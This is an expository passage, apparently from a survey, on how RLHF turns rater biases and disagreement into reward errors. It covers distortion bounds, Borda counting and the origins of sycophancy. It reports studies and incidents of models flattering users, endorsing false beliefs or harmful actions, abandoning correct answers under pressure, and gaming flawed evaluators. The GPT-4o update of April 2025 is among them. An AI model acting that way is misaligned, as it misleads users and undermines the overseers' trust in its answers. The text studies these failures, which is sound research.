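A small error in the model of the rater can matter after strong optimisation. Suppose two answers are equally good, but raters choose the longer one 62% of the time. Their choices differ from unbiased ones by only 0.03 nats. The Bradley-Terry fit gives the longer answer an extra 0.5 points, and RLHF then multiplies the odds of producing it by 1.6 at β = 1 and by 7.4 under the stronger optimisation at β = 4.

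### Two worlds with the same labels

In the simplest case of this ambiguity, raters pick answer A over answer B with probability 1/2 + ε. This could be because A is better and raters favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε. It could also be because B is better and they favour the better answer with probability 1/2 − ε, which leaves a probability of 1/2 + ε for A.

With ε = 0.1 and 10,000 labels, about 6,000 favour A in either world. The labels are equally probable in both worlds, so they should not change a developer's belief about which world is the real one. A developer who thought the first world 90% likely before collecting them should still think it 90% likely afterwards.

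More data does not reduce the loss from this ignorance either. Let γ be the loss in true utility from giving the worse answer. A model that gives A with probability q loses (1 − q) × γ on average in the first world and q × γ in the second. These losses add up to γ, so the model loses at least γ/2 in one or both worlds, however many labels it is trained on.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, sets up two worlds of this kind but derives a different bound. The worlds have opposite rewards on a share α of prompts. On those prompts the label favours the truly better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in one world and 1/2 − ε in the other; elsewhere the labels are coin tosses. With γ now the average loss over all prompts, Gaikwad's first theorem states that after n queries any learner still loses, in the worse of the two worlds, at least

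(γ/4) × exp(−n × α × κ), where κ = 4ε × atanh(2ε)

This bound falls towards zero as n grows, but in the setup as stated, more queries cannot distinguish the two worlds. The bound uses κ, the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability 1/2 + ε and one that does so with probability 1/2 − ε. That would apply if a given answer's chance of winning differed between the worlds. But the better answer and the raters' tendency both reverse, so that chance is the same in each, and the divergence is zero for every n. The inequality is still true, because the real loss is larger than the bound, but it is very loose. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the bound is only 0.004γ after 1,000 queries, while the loss in the worse world is still at least 0.5γ.

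Gaikwad's second theorem fails altogether. Gaikwad assumes an oracle that flags the affected prompts and claims that a majority vote on those prompts then identifies the world. The vote would have to count how often raters chose the truly better answer, but the learner sees only which answer they chose.

Both arguments work if raters favour the better answer with probability 1/2 + ε in both worlds. The labels then differ between the worlds, and each label on an affected prompt supplies κ nats of evidence. But the raters are then merely noisy, so the shrinking bound describes random error. A developer needs evidence from outside the labels to tell the original two worlds apart. A single verified answer to an affected prompt would be enough, because the setup gives raters the same tendency on all affected prompts.

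### Labels from another source

Developers often replace some human labels with judgements from a language model, which are cheaper. This reduces a human bias only if the model does not share it, and the model may add other biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their pairs to three leading models of early 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' choices differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models also chose the version that agreed excessively with the user in roughly 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about 50%.

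When a model disagrees with a human label, either could be wrong. After training on HH-RLHF, the reward model that Revel and colleagues studied still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. They also had GPT-4 judge the pairs, and it had no preference in 73% of them. Where it had one, it agreed with the human label in 86% of the pairs where the reward model had agreed with the label both before and after training, but in only 34% of those where the reward model had disagreed both times. Raters may have mislabelled many of the pairs in the second group, or the two models may share a mistake. A developer can still use such disagreements to decide which pairs to send to an expert.

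Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested adding artificial labels to existing ones. They took pairs in which neither response had a given bias, had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to include it, and labelled the original winner as better. Further training on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones, cut the reward model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. But the new labels reflected the researchers' assumption that each feature deserved a penalty. People had liked the lists, and disagreement on lists rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

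## When raters disagree and one reward is fitted to all of them

Training on raters' choices can lower average utility even if the raters answer honestly and share no systematic error. People want different things, but a standard reward model gives each response a single score for everybody. That score depends on how often people choose the response, which can be a poor guide to how much they care.

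### A majority that cares little

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, X and Y. Sixty percent of users value X at 0.2 and Y at 0, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. Average utility is 0.12 for X (0.6 × 0.2) and 0.40 for Y (0.4 × 1), so X is worse by 0.28.

Suppose each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model in which the gap in score between X and Y is s times the gap between that user's utilities for them. The choice sharpness s measures how reliably choices follow utilities. With s = 10, users in the larger group choose X 88% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so X wins 0.6 × 0.88 ≈ 53% of comparisons. A single Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the choices gives X a reward 0.114 higher than Y's, however many labels the developer collects.

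A base model that gives each answer half the time has an average utility of 0.26. At optimisation strength β = 1, the trained model gives X 53% of the time and average utility falls to 0.25. At β = 10 it gives X 76% of the time and utility is 0.19, and at β = 30 it gives X 97% of the time and utility is 0.13. Even weak optimisation lowers average utility, because the covariance between reward and average utility is negative from the start.

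The result depends on sharp choices. When the sharpness s is below about 8, Y wins most comparisons (56% at s = 1), because users who care little choose almost at random while those who care a lot still choose reliably. As choices become sharper, a mild preference counts for nearly as much as a strong one, so more consistent raters can produce a worse reward.

Calling X worse also assumes that we can compare utilities between people and that average utility is the right standard. Someone who thinks the majority should decide would call the same training a success.

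### Hidden context and Borda counting

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions they received. In their hypothetical example, a chatbot advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

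They prove that with unlimited data and a free score for every response, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats another response from the comparison set. The proof, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give in short form in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, uses the fact that at the best fit each response's predicted average win rate equals its observed one:

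Borda count of y = average over z of 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(y) − r(z)]))

The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda count always means a higher reward.

Borda count reduces to majority vote when there are only two responses, but with more, the outcome also depends on which other responses are in the comparison set. Suppose 60% of users prefer A to B and the rest prefer B to A, so A gets the higher reward. Now add B′, a slightly clumsier paraphrase of B that everyone ranks just below it. A beats both B and B′ 60% of the time, so it averages 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and B′ every time, so it averages 70% and now gets the highest reward, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. Language models produce many such paraphrases. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, but it requires a developer to decide what counts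 as close.

Borda counting also gives raters a reason to lie. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer B′ to B, B's average falls to 40% and B′'s rises only to 50%, so A wins again.

Disagreement does not always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned reward ranks responses by average utility if individual deviations from the average are independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response, and if a mild further condition holds. The Pell Grant case violates the same-distribution assumption because opinions about the grants vary far more than opinions about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons made by raters who disagree.

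### How large the loss can be

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure the loss by a ratio called distortion:

distortion = worst case of (best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained model)

Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the worst case covers every possible population of users. If training must keep the model within some KL divergence of the base model, the best achievable utility is that of the best model within that limit. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best model. In the example above, a model that always gives X has a ratio of 0.40 / 0.12, or about 3.3.

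Their bounds use the quantity

D(s) = (s/2) × (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

which is close to 1 when s is small and close to s/2 when s is large. (They write β for choice sharpness, which has nothing to do with optimisation strength.) The bounds assume unlimited comparisons:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | At least about s for large s; at most D(s)² | Can grow exponentially with s, or without any bound if the responses in a pair are not independent draws |
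| Nash learning from human feedback | D(s) | D(s) |
| Any method, with one comparison per user | At least D(s) | At least D(s) |

No method can guarantee better than D(s) because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. At s = 10, a tiny preference shifts the probability of a choice by 2.5 per unit of utility, while a full-strength preference shifts it by only 0.5 per unit. A small group that strongly prefers one response can therefore exactly balance a large group with a faint preference against it, even though the small group's total gain is five times the large group's total loss. Gölz and colleagues build a population in which every pair of responses splits evenly for this reason. The comparisons then don't show which response has five times the average utility of the rest, and a guess among many responses will almost always miss it.

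Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit without fitting a reward. It searches for a model whose responses win, on average, at least half of their comparisons with those of any other permitted model. If no response beats all the others, the solution may be a mixture of several. The model with the highest average utility is one of the permitted opponents, so the Nash model wins at least half of its comparisons with it. A model with less than 1/D(s) of that highest average utility could not win that often.

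The guarantee limits the loss but does not remove it. X beats Y in 53% of comparisons, so unconstrained Nash learning always gives X, just as strongly optimised RLHF does.

These figures describe worst cases rather than a typical model. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a user might choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time. That corresponds to a sharpness of about 4.6, for which D(s) is 2.34 and the upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit is about 5.5. At this sharpness, Y wins most comparisons in the example, so the reward correctly ranks Y above X. But harm is still possible in other cases. If the 60% preferred X by 0.5 instead of 0.2, X would win 55% of comparisons despite being worse on average by 0.1.

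### Why the choice of pairs matters

The exponential loss arises when the comparisons mostly involve responses that the base model rarely produces. An example based on the construction of Gölz and colleagues has three responses, a, b and c, and s = 10. Two users in 10,000 value b at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Average utility is then about 0.1 for a and 0.0002 for b.

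In a direct comparison, a beats b 73% of the time. But if nearly all comparisons involve c, the rewards of a and b depend on how often each beats c. Because of the two enthusiasts, b beats c about 2.5 times in 10,000 and a about 2.2 times, so b gets the higher reward.

This would not matter if the model could switch to c, which has by far the highest reward. But if the base model splits its output between a and b and almost never produces c, a limit of 0.69 nats allows it to move entirely to a or entirely to b, but not to make c common. RLHF moves it to b, and average utility is about 500 times lower than it would be with a.

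The example is extreme, since c must appear in the comparisons more than 20,000 times as often as a or b. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues show in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that this mismatch between the comparison data and the base model causes the exponential loss. They study RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards and find that, in a representative case, distortion is proportional to s × B, apart from logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between a response's frequency in the comparison data and in the base model. If the two distributions match, distortion is proportional to s, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A developer can therefore avoid the largest losses by collecting comparisons of the base model's own responses rather than reusing comparisons of other models' responses.

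### Reversing a unanimous preference

Borda counting always ranks one response above another if every rater prefers it. A real reward model may not, because it computes all its scores from shared parameters and can't set each one independently. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that when rewards are weighted sums of fixed features, the Bradley-Terry fit and a broad family of similar methods can give the lower reward to the response that every rater prefers.

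The construction uses three responses and a near-copy of each. The table gives one numerical example. The majority, 60% of raters, scores a response as its first feature plus three times its second, and the minority scores it as the negative of its first feature. Every rater ranks all six responses without error.

| Response | Features | Majority's score | Minority's score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
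| a | 2, 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| a′ | 1.9, 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| b | 1, 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| b′ | 0.9, 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| c′ | −0.1, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| c | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All raters prefer c′ to c, but the fitted reward scores c higher. The best fit gives the features weights of about 0.22 and 0.09, mainly because of the comparisons between responses that differ a lot. Since c and c′ have nearly the same features, their comparison has little influence on the weights.

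Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical. A reward model that also learns its features is more flexible than this one, but Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended the failure to richer kinds of reward model. These results don't establish how often the failure occurs in practice.

As a remedy, Ge and colleagues propose a rule that always respects unanimous preferences and otherwise favours responses that win the most majority contests. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) describes another algorithm for weighted-sum rewards. It violated unanimity and majority preferences less often than the Bradley-Terry fit on both synthetic and real preference data. Neither approach measures how much people care, and a rule that respects majorities still chooses X over Y.

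### Learning more about the disagreement

A developer can try to detect hidden context instead of averaging over it. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that output a range of possible scores for each response. They tested these models on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

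| Reward model | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, all labels | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of scores, all labels, judged by the low end | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judging each response by the low end of its range roughly halved the failures and slightly reduced accuracy, even though the model wasn't told which labels came from which instructions. The experiment measured only the reward models' rankings, not the behaviour of a chatbot trained on them. Judging responses this way also penalises any answer that people disagree about, including one that a minority badly needs.

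Asking each person more questions can also help. If each person makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers produces the same data as one split evenly into two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person can be enough to distinguish these populations, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

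If the system knows something about its users, it can give different people different answers. In the first example, giving everyone their preferred answer would raise average utility to 0.52, against 0.40 for Y alone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested a method of this kind on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. They simulated one comparison per person from the ratings, trained on these comparisons, and measured utility with other people's ratings. They defined six overlapping groups by traits such as age and coffee expertise, and the benchmark for each group was its best fixed mixture of coffees within the KL limit. For the worst-off group, the average ratio of the benchmark to the utility achieved was 1.08 with the group-based method and 1.28 with Nash learning for the whole population. Serving the four coffees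 at random, with no training, gave 1.12. Training one policy for everyone raised average utility across the population but lowered it for several groups.

In a companion test with artificial ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", random serving did worst, scoring 1.74 to Nash learning's 1.36, partly because two of the six answers were wrong. A single policy for everyone therefore helped more when some answers were bad by nearly any standard than when the differences were matters of taste.

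The coffee experiment used real opinions but no language model, and Brodkey and colleagues chose its groups by judgement after looking at some of the data. They prove that group information cannot improve the worst-case guarantee if it reveals nothing about what people want. Halpern and colleagues add that tailoring answers to each user may narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already believe.

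## How approval turns into agreement with false beliefs

Raters who like agreement, unlike those who like long answers, favour different answers depending on what the user believes. If one user thinks muscle turns into fat without exercise and another thinks it doesn't, these raters will favour opposite answers to the same question. Collecting equal numbers of prompts from both sides therefore doesn't cancel the bias. A model trained on such choices can learn to endorse whatever the user believes, even when it is false, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy.

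### What raters and reward models prefer

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* that five chatbots of the time were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The researchers then examined whether people reward such behaviour when they judge answers.

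*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, assertiveness and whether a response matched the user's beliefs. Each feature received a value φ of +1, 0 or −1 for each pair. A logistic regression then predicted the human choice from these values, using the Bradley-Terry formula with the weighted sum α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃ in place of the difference in reward.

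Each α measures how much one feature matters when the others are equal. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen. The estimates depend on GPT-4's labels, so if GPT-4 misjudged which answers were true, the regression may have attributed some of the effect of truthfulness to agreement with the user.

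In ordinary data, then, raters slightly favour agreement, and they also favour truth. To test cases where the two conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They generated 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The reward model used to train Claude 2, Anthropic's next chatbot, scored this answer above a correction without an explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. These figures come from unusually persuasive falsehoods, so they don't measure how often the reward model errs in everyday use.

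Crowdworkers who compared the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections also tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. Judging the answers was difficult partly because the crowdworkers had not written the prompts and could not look anything up to check the answers.

Optimisation against the Claude 2 reward had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-N sampling, which selects the highest-scoring of N responses, made the model less likely to accept a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, with N up to 32. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about a poem's author and to praise arguments that the user liked. Both methods used the same reward, but they started from different models.

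### When choices produce a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues derive a condition under which raters' choices lead to a reward that favours agreement. Take a prompt that contains a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree with it and those that correct it. For each mixed pair, with one response of each kind, let P be the probability that raters choose the agreeing one. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that choice:

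B(x) = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

The average weights responses by how often the base model produces them. If raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that they prefer one response to another equal the difference between the two rewards. B is then the average learned reward of the agreeing responses minus that of the correcting ones. Theorem 4 states that B and this difference have the same sign. By the covariance identity, weak optimisation makes agreement more common when B is positive.

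It is not enough for agreement to win most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of the agreeing responses beat any correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of mixed pairs. But a 60% chance has log-odds of 0.41 and a 1% chance has log-odds of −4.60, so

B = 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09

Agreeing responses have the lower average reward because a few crude ones score very badly, so very weak optimisation makes agreement slightly rarer. This soon reverses as training suppresses the crude responses, because the remaining agreeing ones outscore the corrections. If the base model agrees half the time, agreement is back at 50% near β = 0.1 and reaches 57% at β = 1. The sign of B therefore predicts only the first small step. In this example, the type of response that wins most comparisons is a better guide to what follows.

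Real choices never fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Theorem 5 shows that the average reward still favours agreement if

B > ε / (δ × (1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, B must exceed 0.22, which corresponds to winning every mixed pair about 56% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also construct a case with a larger misfit, in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward is on average 0.07 lower for agreement.

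Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may find agreement kinder or more supportive without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same false belief and mistake the agreeing answer for the correct one. The second is most likely when the person rating the answers also wrote the prompt. They therefore conjecture that feedback from people on their own prompts produces more sycophantic models than feedback from independent raters. They did not test this, but it matters for any company that trains on its users' reactions.

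### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured how common the bias is with prompts from Sharma and colleagues' tests, in which a user suggests an answer or challenges one the model has given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored all the responses. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

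They then applied best-of-N to ordinary responses from a different model. A larger N made the selected answers more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. They used the same reward model to measure the bias and to select the answers, so this experiment shows that a bias measured on specially instructed responses carries over to ordinary ones, but not that human raters caused the bias.

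The 30–40% figure is rough. Instructions to support the user may change a response's tone as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may partly be scoring responses for an encouraging style. In one of the prompt wordings they list, the user also suggests the correct answer, so agreeing is not a mistake.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

A developer can counteract the bias by subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a false belief. Let m₁ and m₀ again be the base model's averages of exp(β × r), here for agreeing and correcting responses. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

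λ(x) = the larger of 0 and (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀)

In the example with the crude responses, m₁/m₀ is 1.35 at β = 1, so the penalty is 0.30 and lowers agreement from 57% to 50%. By Theorem 6, the model this penalty produces is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary RLHF optimum among all models that agree no more often than the base model. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response to a prompt, so it preserves RLHF's preferences among those responses and among the corrections.

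Calculating a separate penalty for each prompt takes a lot of computation. A single λ for all prompts with false beliefs can hold agreement at the base model's level on average. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. Shapira and colleagues have not trained a model with their own penalty, so it is unknown how well it preserves the other benefits of RLHF.

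The method depends on a detector that reliably identifies when a response endorses a user's false belief. The developer has to know that the belief is false, or the penalty will also apply when the model agrees with users who are right. Detecting endorsement is difficult because users often only imply what they think, and a response can endorse a belief by omitting facts that contradict it. Optimisation will also exploit the detector's mistakes, as it exploits those of the learned reward. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty only returns agreement to the base model's level, which may already be high.

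### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company thinks made a model update sycophantic. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the user ratings probably amplified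 the shift.

A change of weights could do this even if neither signal changes. Suppose the main reward scores an agreeing answer 0.5 points below a correction, and the thumbs reward scores it 1 point above. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the correction's combined score is 0.2 points higher. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the agreeing answer's combined score is 0.1 points higher.

The checks before release did not prevent the failure. OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. No release test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. Those signals were weak evidence that the training had worked, because an A/B test that relies on users' approval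 has the same biases as a reward built from that approval.

A few days earlier, in a shorter statement titled *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. In its later account, the company blames the combination of changes and calls the thumbs signal "often useful", since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. OpenAI published no measurements of each change's effect, so we don't know whether the thumbs signal alone would have caused the problem. The case is consistent with Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, because ChatGPT users rate answers to their own prompts, but OpenAI reported no comparison with independent raters.

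### Whether users prefer sycophantic models

People rated sycophantic advice more highly than non-sycophantic advice in two experiments with 1,604 participants in total (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*). In the first, participants imagined they had written a post about a personal conflict in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They read an AI response that either took the writer's side or agreed with Reddit. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a critical version of GPT-4o. The table shows how average answers differed between the sycophantic and non-sycophantic versions.

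| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

People gave higher ratings to advice that left them surer of themselves and less willing to apologise. The first experiment is good evidence that approval can reward worse advice, because outside judges had blamed the writer. The second is harder to interpret, because its participants may have been in the right and the critical version was not neutral. It was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants might have rated a balanced adviser higher than the critical one.

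The gap in rated quality was no larger for people's own conflicts than for imagined ones. This does not support the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts, but it is not a fair test of it, because participants in the first experiment also took the user's point of view.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models between March and August 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had blamed the writer, the models cleared the writer of blame in 51% of cases on average. When users described actions that could harm themselves or others, the models endorsed the action in 47% of the responses that took a clear side. Sycophancy was therefore still common in leading models months after the GPT-4o episode, though these tests are too old to show how the leading models of late 2026 behave.

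### The dispute over where sycophancy begins

A 2022 paper by Perez and colleagues, *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, shows that RLHF failed to correct sycophancy, though people often cite it as evidence that RLHF increases it. In its tests, a user describes their background and opinions and then asks the model to choose between two positions. Larger models agreed with the user more often. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) points out that large models did this before any RLHF, and that RLHF neither added to the agreement nor removed it. It also cites a later test of OpenAI's base models that found little or no sycophancy before instruction training, so the original result may not hold for every family of models.

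Researchers can now examine the question stage by stage, because some developers publish versions of their models from each stage of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) did this for three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They measured how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure, how often it shares the user's stated opinion (the 2022 test, on which 50% is neutral), and how often it is too accommodating in personal advice. In the table, "pretrained" means before SFT. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 include a further stage of training on automatically checked answers.

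| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Sharing opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
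| Personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and lowered it in four others. In personal advice, nearly all of the increase in sycophancy came before preference training. On the opinion test, OLMo 3's largest increase came after preference training, during the stage with automatically checked answers.

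These results do not rule out human preferences as a cause of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models wrote much of the SFT data, and that those models had already been through preference training. An open model may therefore learn sycophancy during SFT by imitating a model that learned it from human approval.

Yao and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the earlier findings. They studied 13 versions of open models and separated two behaviours. The first is deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every pretrained model they tested shifted probability towards the named option, and shifted more when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Later training mostly kept this ranking of sources, but it also made the models far more certain of their own answers, so they switched less often even where the claim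 influenced them just as much. Counting only switches can therefore make a model seem less influenced by the claim than it is.

The second behaviour is backing down when the user objects. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training abandoned them more often than its pretrained version, even on questions where the two had been equally certain. The behaviour was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and preference training then reduced it in Tülu 3 and increased it in OLMo 2. The 2022 paper measured agreement with opinions in the prompt, while much of the later work measured resistance to objections, so both sides of the dispute may be right about the behaviour they studied.

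This explanation does not fit all the evidence. In Yang and colleagues' test, the pretrained models abandoned their answers more than the trained ones did. That test used increasingly forceful rebuttals, including reasons and citations, and judged free-form answers, which pretrained models often garble, while Yao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a bare objection.

### Sycophancy from preference data that does not reward it

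How much sycophancy researchers attribute to preference training also depends on the test. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, challenged models on 1,000 questions that all of them had answered correctly. OLMo 3 abandoned its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' test, DPO added only 3.3 percentage points.

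A preference for agreement in the data cannot explain this rise. Blank and colleagues found that the chosen responses agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time.

They traced most of the rise to the models that wrote the responses. For nearly half of the pairs, OLMo 3's developers had used a large model's response as the chosen one and a small model's as the rejected one. The large model gave way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. On these pairs, DPO trains a model to favour text more typical of the large model than of the small one, and the trained model also picked up the large model's tendency to give way, although the data contained no clear examples of it.

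Swapping the labels supports this explanation. After training on these pairs alone, OLMo 3 was sycophantic 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the labels reversed. Across 15 models, each trained on responses from a different pair of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the pair's sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained models' sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 training pairs most closely associated with the behaviour had little effect.

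The mixed-pair statistic would not reveal this problem in the training data. It concerns choices between agreeing with a false belief and correcting it, and the model learned to give way from pairs that rarely involved such a choice. Penalising agreement in those pairs would not remove the problem either. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that are about equally sycophantic.

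## When raters cannot check what they are judging

Raters who neither like flattery nor share a user's false beliefs can still reward a bad response if they cannot see what is wrong with it. A model that works with software tools may run hundreds of commands and then give the rater only a short report. Raters may have ten minutes to check a program that needs an hour, and they usually judge advice before anyone has acted on it. In these cases, raters compare how good the responses look, and developers fit the learned reward to those comparisons. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a flawed evaluator that gives a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score, so training on that score does not favour the proof.

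### What the rater has to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe this condition, called partial observability, mathematically. The rater sees an observation o, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what really happened. Let B(s | o) be the probability that the rater gives to a course of events s after seeing o, and let U(s) be its true utility. To the rater, the response is then worth

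apparent utility = sum over all s of B(s | o) × U(s)

In this model, the rater knows exactly what is desirable and chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula, with apparent utility as the score. If the same events always produce the same observation, the learned reward converges to apparent utility, up to a constant. Adding raters doesn't help, because they all see the same log. The same argument applies to DPO.

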